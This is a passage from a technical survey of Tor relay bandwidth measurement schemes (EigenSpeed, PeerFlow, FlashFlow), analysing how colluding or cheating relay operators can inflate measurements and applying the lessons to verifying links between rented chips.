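A customer who rents chips has more to lose, because they care about the speed they get on an ordinary day. If their chips share network cards or switches with other customers' chips, the owner can pause the other customers' jobs during the test and restart them afterwards. The customer would measure the link's capacity correctly and still get much lower throughput in daily use. Records of transfers during real work would be better evidence, if the owner could not falsify them.

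An owner who knows when an inspector is checking an interconnect limit can defeat the check entirely by slowing the link down for as long as the test lasts.

A verifier therefore has to assume that the prover knows when a test is running. To establish a lower bound on bandwidth, the verifier needs to ask for answers that the receiving chip could produce before the deadline only if the data had crossed the link.

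## Measuring relays through the reports of other relays: EigenSpeed and PeerFlow

EigenSpeed and PeerFlow, two proposed replacements for Tor's scanners, use no test traffic, so a relay has none to treat specially. Relays already exchange users' data with thousands of other relays, and both systems rely on those peers to report how much data they exchanged or how fast it moved. However, an attacker who runs several relays can have them report favorably on each other, even for traffic they never exchanged.

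### How EigenSpeed turns reports into weights

*EigenSpeed* (Snader and Borisov, 2009) proposed that each relay keep a running average of the speed of its individual streams with every other relay. In the Tor version, the directory authorities collect these averages in a matrix *T*, where *T*ᵢⱼ is the speed that relay *i* reports for relay *j*. They ignore what a relay reports about itself and replace each pair's two reports with the smaller one. Then they divide each row by its sum, so that each relay splits one unit of credit among its peers.

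The weights are the principal eigenvector of this normalised matrix, the list of weights that stays the same when multiplied by it:

weight of *j* = sum over all *i* of (weight of *i* × share of *i*'s credit that goes to *j*).

Reports from fast relays therefore count for more. This makes sense because a slow relay mostly measures its own bottleneck.

Taking the smaller report stops a relay from gaining weight by reporting almost no speed for its honest peers. Otherwise, the relay could receive credit from them and pass hardly any back, so its weight would grow with every multiplication. With the rule, its low reports also reduce the speeds that others can credit to it.

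Because the two reports for each pair are now equal, a relay's weight in the eigenvector is the sum of its speeds with all other relays, divided by the total of these sums across all relays. Suppose relays A and B exchange streams at 4 Mbit/s, and every other pair among A, B, C and D does so at 1 Mbit/s. C and D then falsely report a speed of 100 Mbit/s between themselves.

| Relay | Sum of speeds, honest reports | Weight | Sum of speeds, C and D collude | Weight |
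|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 33.3% | 6 | 2.8% |
| B | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 33.3% | 6 | 2.8% |
| C | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 16.7% | 1 + 1 + 100 = 102 | 47.2% |
| D | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 16.7% | 1 + 1 + 100 = 102 | 47.2% |

The colluders' combined weight rises from 33% to 94%. Taking the smaller report does not help, because C and D both report 100.

Snader and Borisov's main defence is to stop the calculation early. The calculation starts with all the weight on a few trusted relays and repeatedly multiplies by the matrix. If A and B are the trusted relays, C and D together hold 33% after one multiplication, which is their honest share, but 55% after two and 69% after three. In a large network where honest relays give the colluders little credit, weight shifts to them more slowly. In one of Snader and Borisov's simulations, ten colluders still inflated their weights about fourfold, and one of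 them rose from 287th place to 3rd.

They therefore added a check that compares each relay's reports with the final weights and excludes relays whose reports differ too much. This removed seven of the ten colluders and left the others with only a slight advantage. The version in Snader's thesis also excludes any relay whose weight grows by more than 10% between the first and second multiplications. In the example above, the weight of C and D grows by 65% between those multiplications, but it would not change under honest reports.

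### Attacks on EigenSpeed

Johnson and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade these checks or turn them against honest relays. A simpler flaw was that EigenSpeed gave every new or excluded relay a weight of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of relays. A botnet of 20,000 computers could join a network of 7,000 honest relays and get 74% of the weight while contributing almost no bandwidth. Tor could prevent this by giving new and excluded relays almost no weight, but then any honest relay that failed a check would get almost no traffic.

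Johnson and colleagues used a 2015 Tor relay list with 5,589 usable relays to test how easily an attacker could make honest relays fail. They assumed that all honest pairs measured the same speed, which favours EigenSpeed because the honest reports then agree.

In the framing attack, the attacker's relays provide normal speeds to the trusted relays and to the honest relays they want to frame, but none to other honest relays. They also falsely report normal speeds among themselves. The first multiplication passes weight from the trusted relays to the attacker's relays, and the second passes some of it on to the framed relays. The framed relays' weight then grows by more than 20%, twice the recommended limit, so the growth check excludes them.

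| Trusted relays (share of honest relays) | Attacker's relays | Attacker's share of bandwidth | Honest relays framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 (5%) | 447 | 1.92% | 1,118 |
| 559 (10%) | 558 | 2.83% | 1,118 |
| 1,118 (20%) | 558 | 2.83% | 559 |
| 1,677 (30%) | 558 | 3.00% | 112 |

Even the result in the last row is serious, because the attacker can repeat the attack with new relays and choose large targets. The 464 largest relays supplied half of the network's observed bandwidth.

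Tor could raise the growth limit above 20% to protect honest relays, but that would allow another attack. In this attack, the attacker's relays provide normal speeds to the trusted relays and no bandwidth to other honest relays. They report that their speeds with each other are 15 to 100 times the normal rate. Their reports then match the final weights more closely than do the reports of honest relays that Tor does not specifically trust. Any threshold strict enough to exclude the attacker's relays would therefore exclude all those honest relays too.

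| Trusted relays | Attacker's relays | Invented speed (× normal) | Share of bandwidth | Share of weight | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 4,191 | 100 | 3.49% | 98.2% | 28.1 |
| 559 | 2,235 | 100 | 3.70% | 93.9% | 25.4 |
| 1,118 | 1,117 | 100 | 3.70% | 79.5% | 21.5 |
| 1,677 | 1,397 | 15 | 6.52% | 48.5% | 7.4 |

The introduction to the PeerFlow paper gives a much higher figure, stating that an attacker on EigenSpeed could receive up to 420 times the client traffic it should. None of the paper's experiments produces that number. The highest inflation factor in its tables is 28.1, which Johnson and colleagues also use when they later compare EigenSpeed with PeerFlow.

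### How PeerFlow counts traffic

PeerFlow, Johnson and colleagues' own design, uses counts of the bytes that relays exchange instead of stream speeds. Colluding relays can fake byte counts as easily as speeds, so PeerFlow limits how much each report can affect the result.

The measurers are the largest relays in each circuit position, enough of them to supply 75% of that position's capacity. In Tor data from January 2015, this gave 400 guards, 749 middle relays and 145 exits, out of 5,917 relays. Each measurer counts the bytes it exchanges with a target relay and scales up the count:

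inferred total = (bytes counted + random noise) ÷ probability that clients choose this measurer for its position.

For example, if clients choose a guard 2% of the time and it exchanges 30 GB with a relay, its estimate of the relay's total traffic would be about 1,500 GB.

Without the noise, a malicious website could send a visitor an unusual amount of data, then search the reports for a middle relay that had exchanged the same amount with the exit. A similar search could lead to the guard. The noise averages 10 MiB in size and is meant to hide transfers of up to 1 MiB, so larger transfers get weaker protection.

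The directory authorities sort the inferred totals for a relay from highest to lowest. Each measurer's voting weight is based on the traffic that PeerFlow has previously credited it with carrying. The authorities discard reports from both ends of the list, up to a fraction λ of the voting weight at each end, and pool the rest. Without trusted relays, λ is 0.256.

Suppose ten measurers have 10% of the voting weight each, and clients choose them equally often. Eight infer that a relay carried 100 GB, while two colluders report 10,000 GB. Trimming removes the two highest and two lowest reports, and the remaining six average 100 GB. If a third measurer joins the colluders, one false report remains after trimming and the average rises to 1,750 GB. Trimming therefore stops colluders from inflating the result only while they have less than λ of the voting weight.

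A higher λ would tolerate more colluders, but an attacker would need to exchange traffic with fewer measurers because the authorities would discard more low reports. Johnson and colleagues chose 0.256 because it maximizes the size of attacker that PeerFlow can contain when there are no trusted relays.

PeerFlow also updates voting weights less often than consensus weights, so an attacker has to carry traffic for some time before its relays gain influence over others.

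If Tor has relays that it trusts, their combined estimate sets a ceiling and a floor for the result. The floor is

ceiling × τ ÷ (0.75 × (1 − λ)),

where τ is the trusted relays' share of capacity in each position. For τ = 20%, the paper sets λ to 0.497, so the result has to lie between 53% and 100% of the trusted estimate. The ceiling limits how much colluders can inflate their own traffic, and the floor limits how much they can understate an honest relay's. Johnson and colleagues thought that trusted relays could plausibly carry 15 to 25% of Tor's traffic, because organisations close to the Tor Project ran many of the largest ones.

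### From traffic counts to weights

Traffic counts alone would leave an idle relay with a low weight forever, so PeerFlow still uses self-reports to find spare capacity. A relay that reports more capacity than it has demonstrated can get a weight up to 25% above the demonstrated amount. If it then carries more traffic, its demonstrated capacity rises and its weight can increase again in the next period. The slow relay in the earlier TorFlow example, which could carry 10 Mbit/s but reported 1,000, would get a weight of 12.5 and stay there.

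A relay enters probation if it carries much less than expected but reports that it could have carried more. A 25% shortfall is the suggested trigger when there are no trusted relays. In the next period, the relay can add labelled dummy traffic to its normal load. The measurers send the dummy traffic back and count it, so an honest relay that happened to attract few users can keep its weight.

New relays have no traffic for their peers to count, so a bandwidth authority gives each one a download test, which the relay can recognise and cheat. PeerFlow limits the harm by using new relays only in the middle of circuits and by capping their combined share of selections at a small percentage, such as 5%. After one measurement period, a relay's weight depends on its peers' reports.

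### How much an attacker can still gain

Johnson and colleagues proved a bound on how far an attacker's share of weight can exceed its share of traffic. If there are no trusted relays and the attacker starts with no voting weight, the bound is a factor of about 4.5. The bound holds if the trimmed reports do not underestimate honest relays. In a 2017 talk, they separated out the first three factors in the table below. The fourth comes from the 25% growth allowance.

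| What the attacker does | Factor |
|---|---|
| Exchanges data on only one side of its relays, without forwarding it | 2 |
| Exchanges data only with measurers | 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 |
| Avoids the measurers whose low reports the authorities will discard | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.256) = 1.34 |
| Reports spare capacity that it does not have | 1.25 |

The first factor arises because an honest relay that forwards 1 GB must receive 1 GB and send 1 GB. PeerFlow estimates the traffic on the client side and on the destination side, and credits the relay with the larger amount. A cheating relay can exchange 2 GB on one side and get twice the credit for the same use of its link. But it gains the full factor only if it forwards no user traffic, which clients would probably notice.

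An attacker can also use its inflated weight to gain votes. If its relays hold a fraction α of the voting weight, they can report whatever they like about each other, so the attacker needs to exchange real traffic with only 1 − λ − α of the measurers by voting weight. Johnson and colleagues simulated this feedback until the attacker's weight stopped growing. Without trusted relays, an attacker with up to 4% of the network's capacity ended with an inflation factor below 4.6. Its share of the weight was at most about 18%, below the 25.6% at which trimming fails. Traudt and colleagues point out that an attacker with more than 4% of capacity can eventually obtain an arbitrarily large share of the weight.

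Whatever the attacker's size, trusted relays limit the inflation factor to 2 ÷ τ, where τ is their share of the network's capacity. If τ is 20%, the limit is 10, and an attacker with 1% of capacity can get up to about 9% of the weight. The same attacker would get 64% with the 177-fold attack on TorFlow.

### Performance and speed

Johnson and colleagues compared PeerFlow with TorFlow in the simulated network they had used to attack TorFlow. They also tested an ideal system in which each relay's weight equalled its link speed. The relays' median combined throughput was 427 MiB/s with PeerFlow, 438 with TorFlow and 484 with the ideal weights. PeerFlow's weights typically differed from the relays' capacities by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 10 for TorFlow's.

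Better weights did not always make downloads faster. Three quarters of the 320 KiB downloads finished within 1.44 seconds under PeerFlow, 1.51 under TorFlow, and 2.00 under the ideal weights. Johnson and colleagues did not explain this result. Their prototype left out probation, but they estimated from the simulations that the dummy traffic would average at most 2.38 KiB/s across the network.

The main practical drawback is having to wait for enough traffic to outweigh the privacy noise. PeerFlow is designed to give a 90% chance that the noise is less than a tenth of the traffic counted. For a single count, that requires about 230 MiB of traffic between the target relay and the measurer. A busy relay reaches this quickly, but a slow one may take weeks.

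Using Tor's January 2015 traffic, Johnson and colleagues estimated that relays with half of the network's capacity would need at most 27.7 hours per measurement, and relays with three quarters of it would need at most 70.7 hours. The slowest relays, which together had 3.2% of capacity, would need more than 14 days. Tor could cut the longest measurement time to 13.2 days by raising its minimum speeds by a factor of 2.5 and excluding relays that fell short.

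### Objections and Tor's decision

Sendner and colleagues favour methods based on user traffic but warn that existing versions are vulnerable to attackers with many false identities. EigenSpeed has this weakness because the botnet needs only network addresses. PeerFlow is better protected, because an attacker who splits one server into a thousand relays gains no voting weight. A flood of new relays could still crowd honest newcomers out of the small share of traffic reserved for new relays.

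PeerFlow still makes some use of self-reports. In *over-report of observed / self-measure bandwidth on fast hardware*, a ticket in Tor's bug tracker, starlight (2018) described relays' overestimates of their own speed as important to both TorFlow and PeerFlow. In the same discussion, starlight argued that only the relay itself can reliably determine its capacity, and that PeerFlow's design implicitly reflects this. But a relay has to carry more traffic before PeerFlow lets it grow by another 25%, so it gains much less from a false report than it would under TorFlow.

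The developers' messages suggest that Tor passed over both systems for practical reasons. In *Evaluate Active EigenSpeed/Hybrid Eigenspeed*, Perry (writing as mikeperry, 2012) explained that Tor had never used EigenSpeed because its passive version could not measure fast relays. He suggested sending small bursts of test packets, or keeping the scanners for fast relays and using EigenSpeed for slow ones, but called either option a research project. In *Decentralized measurement for network load balancing*, the same ticket under a new title, cass (2016) noted that progress seemed to have stalled in 2014 and asked whether the work still needed funding.

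PeerFlow briefly revived interest. In May 2017, cypherpunks (2017) posted the paper to the ticket, and two days later nickm (2017) raised the ticket's priority from medium to high. That October, someone replying on a Tor Project (2017) mailing list called PeerFlow a contender to replace the old scanners but knew of no follow-up research or implementation. In December, a participant in a Tor Project discussion argued that a conventional scanner would probably be much easier to finish, because developers understood the design better and had already written code. Another participant doubted this because nobody seemed to know exactly what TorFlow did.

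Tor then built sbws. Jansen and Johnson, who co-wrote the PeerFlow paper, later developed FlashFlow with Traudt, and the Tor Project then drew up a plan to deploy it.

### Why peer reports cannot verify a link between two chips

PeerFlow can withstand colluding relays' false reports about each other only because honest relays hold most of the voting weight. If one company owns both chips on a link, no honest peer observes the traffic between them, so both chips can report the same invented byte count without being outvoted.

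EigenSpeed would reveal even less about an isolated pair of chips. It measures relays relative to each other, so it would give each chip half the weight whether the pair reported 1 Gbit/s or 10 Tbit/s.

A verifier could add a trusted chip of its own to the cluster, much as Tor could use trusted relays, but it would learn little about the links between the other chips. Snader and Borisov treat bandwidth as a property of a relay rather than of a particular link, because the bottleneck on an internet path is usually near one of its ends. The speed of traffic between a trusted relay and another relay is therefore some evidence of the other relay's overall speed. But the speed between a trusted chip and chip A is little evidence of the speed of a separate link from A to chip B. The verifier would need evidence from A and B themselves, such as their answers to a timed challenge.

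## FlashFlow: filling a relay with random data for thirty seconds

FlashFlow measures a relay's capacity by overloading it. Trusted machines send the relay more random data than it can forward, the relay returns as much as it can, and the machines count the bytes that come back. The relay knows it is being tested and no other relays take part, so the test doesn't depend on disguising its traffic or on other relays being honest. Traudt and colleagues calculate that a cheating relay can raise its measured capacity by a factor of at most 1.33.

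### One measurement, step by step

Each bandwidth authority has its own team of measurers, which are machines used only for measuring relays. To start a test, the authority opens an authenticated connection to the relay and gives it the measurers' public keys. The relay accepts test traffic only from those measurers, so a stranger cannot use the test to overload the relay.

Together, the measurers open 160 connections to the relay. Each connection carries a circuit that ends at the relay, so a slow second relay cannot lower the result as it can in TorFlow and sbws. A single connection could not use all of a fast relay's capacity, because operating systems limit how much data can be in transit on each one. Filling a 1 Gbit/s path with a round trip of 118 milliseconds, the median in one set of internet measurements, requires about 14 MiB in transit. The researchers' Linux machines allowed at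 most 4 MiB for incoming data, which limits one connection to about 280 Mbit/s at that round-trip time. In trials, the slowest measurer, in India, reached its top speed with 160 connections.

For 30 seconds, the measurers send the relay random data in cells, Tor's fixed-size packets of 514 bytes. The relay decrypts each cell, as it would for a user, and sends back the result. It cannot compute the result before the cell arrives, because the data is random. The measurers record about one cell in 100,000 and check that the relay returned the correct result.

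The relay keeps serving its users during the test, at a reduced rate if necessary, and reports how much user traffic it forwarded each second. The authority calculates

estimate for one second = test data returned + credited user traffic,

where the credited amount is the relay's own figure up to a limit. The median of the 30 one-second estimates becomes the capacity estimate, so a stall of a few seconds does not affect it. The directory authorities then take the median of the different teams' results, as they do with today's scanners. A dishonest team can therefore do little harm as long as most directory authorities rely on honest ones.

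### How much data the measurers must supply

To find a relay's limit, the measurers have to offer more data than it can return. They also need spare capacity, because internet paths often deliver less than their nominal speed. Traudt and colleagues tried supplying between 1.5 and 2.5 times a relay's true capacity. They chose 2.25, the smallest multiple that produced no results below 80% of true capacity.

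The authority does not know the true capacity in advance, so it starts from a guess. It allows for results up to 20% too low or 5% too high, which gives

supply = 2.25 × (1.05 ÷ 0.80) × guess ≈ 2.95 × guess.

The authority accepts the result if it is less than 1.05 times the guess. A higher result means the relay may have been too fast for the test. The authority then raises its guess to the result or twice the old guess, whichever is larger, and tests again.

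For a relay the authority already knows, the guess is the previous estimate, and one test is usually enough. For a new relay, the guess is the 75th percentile of relay capacities. Traudt and colleagues used 51 Mbit/s for this in their simulation of July 2019. The table shows the tests of a new relay with a true capacity of 750 Mbit/s, assuming no user traffic and no measurement error.

| Test | Guess (Mbit/s) | Supply (Mbit/s) | Returned (Mbit/s) | Accept if below (Mbit/s) |
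|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 151 | 151 | 54 |
| 2 | 151 | 445 | 445 | 158 |
| 3 | 445 | 1,313 | 750 | 467 |
| 4 | 890 | 2,627 | 750 | 934 |

The third test gives the right figure, but the authority cannot rely on it because the supply was only 1.75 times the result. Tor's proposal 316, Traudt and colleagues' plan for deploying FlashFlow, limits each authority to two tests of a relay in 24 hours. These four tests would therefore take more than a day, still much less than the weeks a fast new relay can need under Tor's current system.

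### Why lying about user traffic gains at most a third

The measurers cannot check the relay's figure for user traffic, so FlashFlow limits how much of it counts. An honest relay keeps user traffic to a fraction *r* of everything it forwards during a test. If it returns *x* of test data and forwards *y* of user traffic, then *y* is at most *r* × (*x* + *y*), which rearranges to

*y* ≤ *x* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

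The authority ignores any claim above this amount, so the highest possible estimate is *x* + *x* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*), which equals *x* ÷ (1 − *r*). A cheating relay can stop serving users and use its whole capacity for test data, so *x* is at most its real capacity. With the suggested *r* of 0.25, the relay can therefore inflate its estimate by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33.

The table applies this rule to a relay that can really move 750 Mbit/s.

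| What the relay does | Test data returned | User traffic claimed | User traffic credited | Estimate (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with many users | 562.5 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 750 |
| Honest, with few users | 700 | 50 | 50 | 750 |
| Drops its users and claims the maximum | 750 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Drops its users and claims far more | 750 | 5,000 | 250 | 1,000 |

A smaller *r* would further limit how much a relay could inflate its estimate, but it would slow down more users. At 10%, the inflation factor would be at most 1.11, but any relay with more than a tenth of its capacity in use would have to limit user traffic during tests. At 50%, a cheating relay could double its estimate. Even at 25%, many relays would have to limit user traffic, because Tor carried about 200 Gbit/s in mid-2019, roughly a third of the 608 Gbit/s that Traudt and colleagues took as its capacity.

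### Catching forged cells

A relay could try to save work by skipping the decryption, or by sending invented cells before the real ones arrive. The spot checks are meant to catch this. A relay that returns 1 Gbit/s for 30 seconds sends back 3.75 GB, or about 7.3 million cells. If the measurers record each cell with probability *p* = 1/100,000, they keep about 73 cells, or 37 kB.

If the relay forges *k* cells, the chance that none of them is among the recorded ones is

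(1 − *p*)^*k*.

The paper prints the exponent as −*k*, which is an obvious mistake because it would make the probability greater than 1. The last column below shows how much the relay could gain if forging cells took no effort.

| Share of cells forged | Forged cells (*k*) | Chance of escaping | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73,000 | 48% | 1% |
| 5% | 365,000 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 730,000 | 0.07% | 11% |
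| 100% | 7.3 million | about 2 in 10³² | Limited only by how fast the relay can send |

A relay that forges 1% of the cells succeeds about half the time but gains almost nothing. Forging all of them could gain a lot for some relays, such as one with a fast connection and a slow processor, but it has practically no chance of success.

The same sampling rate gives much weaker protection on slow relays. At 10 Mbit/s, a whole test contains only 73,000 cells, so a relay that forges every one of them escapes 48% of the time. Proposal 316 therefore suggests dividing the cells into equal groups and checking one random cell in each. A relay that forges everything then fails in the first group. Its safest way to cheat is to forge one cell per group. With groups of 125, a 10 Mbit/s relay would have to get through 584 groups, and its chance of success would be

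(124 ÷ 125)^584 ≈ 0.9%,

in return for skipping less than 1% of the work.

Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's founders, suggested checking every cell instead of a sample. A measurer could use a short secret key to generate data that looks random to anyone without the key. It could then regenerate the data to check what came back, instead of storing a copy. Traudt (2020), in *Proposal 316*, replied that sampling was meant to keep the measurers from becoming the bottleneck. In the prototype, a measurer's processor had reached its limit before the relay did. The notes of a developers' meeting that October, in *Update to Proposal 316* (Traudt, Mathewson and Perry, 2020), nevertheless favour the keyed generator, assuming it can be made fast enough.

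### Tests at secret, random times

Each bandwidth authority tests a relay once a day at a random time. The authorities derive the timetable from a random seed that only they have, and the relay gets no advance notice of a test. This is meant to stop operators who have high capacity for only part of the day, such as those who rent extra bandwidth by the hour.

If a relay is fast for a fraction *q* of the day and *n* authorities test it at independent times, it gets a high median only if more than half of the tests fall in its fast hours. For odd *n*, the probability is

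sum over all *k* > *n*/2 of C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of *n*. With Tor's seven bandwidth authorities, the relay would need at least four fast results.

| Share of the day the relay is fast | Chance of a high median |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 93% |

An operator can improve on these odds by watching for the tests. Once four authorities have recorded a high speed, the other three cannot lower the median, and the relay can slow down until the next day's tests. On average, the fourth of seven random tests comes halfway through the day.

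Random timing also gives no protection if the relay can speed up as soon as a test starts. Traudt and colleagues argue that 30 seconds leaves little time for this. That is plausible if the operator has to order more bandwidth from a provider, but a relay that shares a machine with other programs could pause them almost immediately. The result is a median, so the relay can be slow for the first 14 seconds without lowering it.

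Sendner and colleagues also object that FlashFlow by design lets relays tell its test circuits from user circuits, and that relays can accept or refuse tests from particular authorities. An operator with several relays on one machine could refuse some tests so that the relays are not tested at the same time.

A relay could also defeat the random timetable by refusing tests. Under proposal 316, a relay may decline a test, and the authority keeps its latest estimate for up to a week. Suppose a relay is fast a quarter of the time and declines every test in its slow hours. A given authority then has a 1 − 0.75⁷, or 87%, chance of getting at least one fast result in seven daily attempts. Most authorities would hold only fast results for the relay, unless they counted a refusal as a slow result.

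The secret timetable helps protect honest relays from an attacker who floods them with traffic during their tests to lower their weight and drive their users elsewhere. An attacker who doesn't know the test times would have to keep up the flood for most of the day. Adding many new relays to the network would not stop the tests, because the authorities schedule existing relays first and then new ones in the order they arrive.

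### Accuracy and speed

To test the method over the internet, Traudt and colleagues ran a relay in Fremont, California, and measured it from Santa Rosa, Washington, Bangalore and Amsterdam. They limited the relay to 10, 250, 500 or 750 Mbit/s, or left it unlimited, and used different combinations of measurers. They repeated each measurement seven times over 24 hours.

The researchers established the relay's true capacity separately, by loading it with more and more simulated clients and reading the relay's own counters. This works only with a relay that the researchers control. The true capacity was 741 Mbit/s when the relay was limited to 750 Mbit/s, and 890 Mbit/s without a limit.

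FlashFlow's estimates were within 11% of the true capacity in 95% of the trials. All but one were between 20% below and 5% above the true capacity. If a cheating relay also benefited from the largest error in its favour, a 5% overestimate, its inflation factor would rise from 1.33 to about 1.4 (1.05 × 1.33).

The 30-second length also came from experiments. The researchers took 60-second tests and calculated what the median would have been after 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The 30-second results had the narrowest range, from 84% to 101% of the true capacity.

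In another experiment, a relay in the same data center ran on the live Tor network for 60 days, until it was carrying 50 Mbit/s of user traffic on average. Its limit was 250 Mbit/s and *r* was 10%, so user traffic fell to 25 Mbit/s during the test, as intended. The sum of test and user traffic matched the relay's own total. User traffic returned to its earlier level as soon as the test ended.

Traudt and colleagues also simulated how long one team would need to measure the whole network. They used archived data for July 2019 and three measurers with 1 Gbit/s each. On the median day, the network had 6,419 relays with a combined capacity of 608 Gbit/s, and the team could measure them all in 599 slots of 30 seconds, or five hours. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number:

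608 × 2.95 ÷ 3 ≈ 598 slots.

The team's bandwidth therefore limited how quickly it could measure relays, and the simulated schedule used almost all of that bandwidth. New relays waited a median of 30 seconds and at most 13 minutes for their measurements.

A real deployment would take longer and need more bandwidth than the simulation. The simulation left no time between tests, but proposal 316 suggests slots of about 60 seconds to allow for connection setup, which would double the total time from five hours to ten. Relays have also become faster. The fastest one in December 2026 reported 1.18 Gbit/s, so a team would need about 3.5 Gbit/s to test it, more than the three simulated measurers had.

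### Effects on Tor's performance

More accurate capacity estimates should help Tor spread its traffic better. Traudt and colleagues tested this in Shadow, a network simulator, with a private Tor network of 328 relays and traffic equivalent to that of 40,000 users. They first measured the simulated relays with FlashFlow and TorFlow, then ran the network with the weights from each.

FlashFlow misallocated 4% of the total weight relative to the relays' true capacities, compared with 29% for TorFlow. Downloads also became faster and more reliable.

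| Result at normal load | FlashFlow compared with TorFlow |
|---|---|
| Median time for 50 KiB | 15% shorter |
| Median time for 1 MiB | 29% shorter |
| Median time for 5 MiB | 37% shorter |
| Median rate of failed transfers | 0%, down from 5% |

FlashFlow's advantage grew with traffic. Adding 30% more load raised total throughput by 29% with FlashFlow's weights but only 18% with TorFlow's. TorFlow's median failure rate reached 23%, while FlashFlow's stayed at zero. Even with the extra load, FlashFlow's downloads were faster than TorFlow's were at normal load.

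These results fit poorly with the PeerFlow simulations, in which weights that exactly matched link speeds made some downloads slower. The two simulated networks differed in their relays, clients and traffic, so the benefit of accurate weights may depend on details that a simulation can get wrong.

### Burst speed and sustained speed

Traudt and colleagues acknowledge that a 30-second test may measure a relay's burst speed instead of the speed it can sustain. Some hosting providers let a server send quickly for a while and then slow it down. FlashFlow handles this well if the slowdown comes within the first 15 seconds, because most of the one-second estimates then show the lower speed.

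Suppose a provider allows 1 Gbit/s until the server has used up a burst allowance, and 200 Mbit/s after that. If the allowance lasts 10 seconds, the median is 200 Mbit/s, which is the correct sustained rate. If it lasts 20 seconds, the median is 1 Gbit/s, an inflation factor of 5. An average would overstate the sustained rate in both cases, giving 467 Mbit/s in the first and 733 Mbit/s in the second, though in the second it would be closer than the median.

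The allowance needed to inflate the median is fairly small. The server has to exceed its sustained rate by 800 Mbit/s for just over 15 seconds, which uses about 12 gigabits (1.5 GB). If unused allowance builds up at 200 Mbit/s, an idle server restores that amount in a minute. The allowance would then be full for every authority's test, and taking the median of seven tests would not correct the error.

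Repeated tests do help when the burst speed comes from a shared network that happens to be quiet. Some of the tests will fall in busy periods, so the median should be close to the usual speed.

The direct remedy for a burst allowance is a longer test. If the result is a median, the test must last more than twice as long as the burst, so a ten-minute burst needs a test of more than twenty minutes. Seven such tests a day would restrict a relay's user traffic for more than two hours. FlashFlow's 30-second tests take up only three and a half minutes a day, but they miss longer bursts.

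### Relays that refuse users

FlashFlow also cannot detect whether a relay serves users between tests, so a relay that refuses all users can still get an accurate capacity estimate.

This makes the usual comparison with TorFlow misleading. Traudt and colleagues compare FlashFlow's factor of 1.33 with TorFlow's 177, but the 177 is a relay's weight relative to the traffic it carries, while the 1.33 is a relay's estimate relative to its real capacity. Under FlashFlow, a relay that had a 300 Mbit/s link and refused all users could still get an estimate of up to 400 Mbit/s, so its weight per byte carried would have no upper limit.

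FlashFlow's main advance is that it limits how much a relay can exaggerate its capacity. The 10 Mbit/s relay in the earlier TorFlow example would get an estimate of at most about 13 Mbit/s, whatever it reported. To attract more users, its operator would have to pay for a faster connection, even if that connection sat idle between tests.

Traudt and colleagues expect relays that refuse users to be easy to notice, and leave their detection to future work. For relays that drop users only during tests, proposal 316 suggests running an ordinary stream through the relay before, during and after a measurement. If the stream stopped when the test began, the relay's reported user traffic would be doubtful. This check works only if the relay cannot recognise the stream and treat it differently.

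### Proposal 316

Traudt, Johnson, Jansen and Perry submitted FlashFlow to the Tor Project as proposal 316 in April 2020. They planned to start with relays whose operators had volunteered, since the relay software would ship with FlashFlow tests switched off. A single machine with a 1 Gbit/s connection would then collect data for study. The results would affect Tor's weights only after further experiments, replacing either sbws or the self-reports it uses.

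In June 2020, Mathewson objected that the tests could help someone identify users. A test reduces user traffic through a busy relay for half a minute. An observer who saw the same drop in a user's connection elsewhere could infer that the connection passed through that relay. Mathewson also worried about relays reporting their user traffic second by second, because Tor had already decided that much less detailed figures were too revealing to publish.

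Traudt answered that bandwidth authorities would probably trust only measurers they ran themselves. In September, *Update to Proposal 316* added that relays with little traffic would not have to slow down, and that the authorities could test known relays weekly instead of daily. Another idea was to divide the relays into ten groups and have each group restrict its user traffic for 36 minutes while the authorities tested its members. A drop in traffic would then reveal only the group, but users would have slower connections for longer.

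Mathewson added the revised proposal to Tor's specifications that month, still as a draft. At the October meeting, developers discussed having relays report one total for user traffic at the end of each test, which would reveal less but might make the estimate slightly less accurate. They also considered using most of a relay's bandwidth only in occasional tests and perhaps 10% in the others.

Tor was still introducing sbws, one directory authority at a time. According to the meeting notes, if FlashFlow started before this was finished, developers would struggle to tell which system had caused a problem. Tor also had few automatic checks that the network was working properly after a change.

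Although Perry co-wrote the proposal, his *Update to Proposal 316* (2020) called for further experiments on the live network. Performance graphs from around the time of the 2019 flooding experiment had worried developers, and the proposal left open whether the experiment had caused the problem. The problem did not appear in the Shadow simulator, but Perry was not convinced that it had gone away, because Shadow did not include machines running several relays, relays limited by their processors, or lasting imbalances in the network's load. He proposed trying combinations of FlashFlow, sbws and the flooding test for about a week at a time, before all relays had upgraded.

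Tor instead continued with scanners that work on unmodified relays. The Tor Project's *Triage bandwidth scanner tickets* lists three scanner projects: TorFlow, sbws and its successor, onbasca. In January 2026, the Tor Project's *Tor proposals by status* still listed FlashFlow as a draft, under the heading "incomplete works".

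## One machine or fabric passed off as many: shared capacity and simultaneous tests

FlashFlow limits how far a single relay can overstate its capacity, but an operator can run several relays on one machine or behind one internet connection. If the authorities test these relays at different times, each test measures the full capacity of the shared link, so ten relays behind a 1 Gbit/s link can get credit for a total of 10 Gbit/s. If the authorities tested all ten at once, the relays would have to share the link, and their results would add up to 1 Gbit/s.

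Honest relays cause the same error. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Tor Relays' Advertised Bandwidths*, a mailing-list thread about the 2019 flooding experiment, the researcher running it warned that the script tested one relay at a time, so several relays on one network card would each appear to have the whole card. The experiment's total of about 550 Gbit/s may therefore count some cards more than once. When the Tor Project planned to repeat the test, a relay operator pointed out that two of the relays shared a card. Koppen (2021), in *New round of measuring the accuracy of Tor relays' advertised bandwidth*, agreed and saw only a slight chance that their 20-second tests would overlap.

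### The MirageFlow experiments

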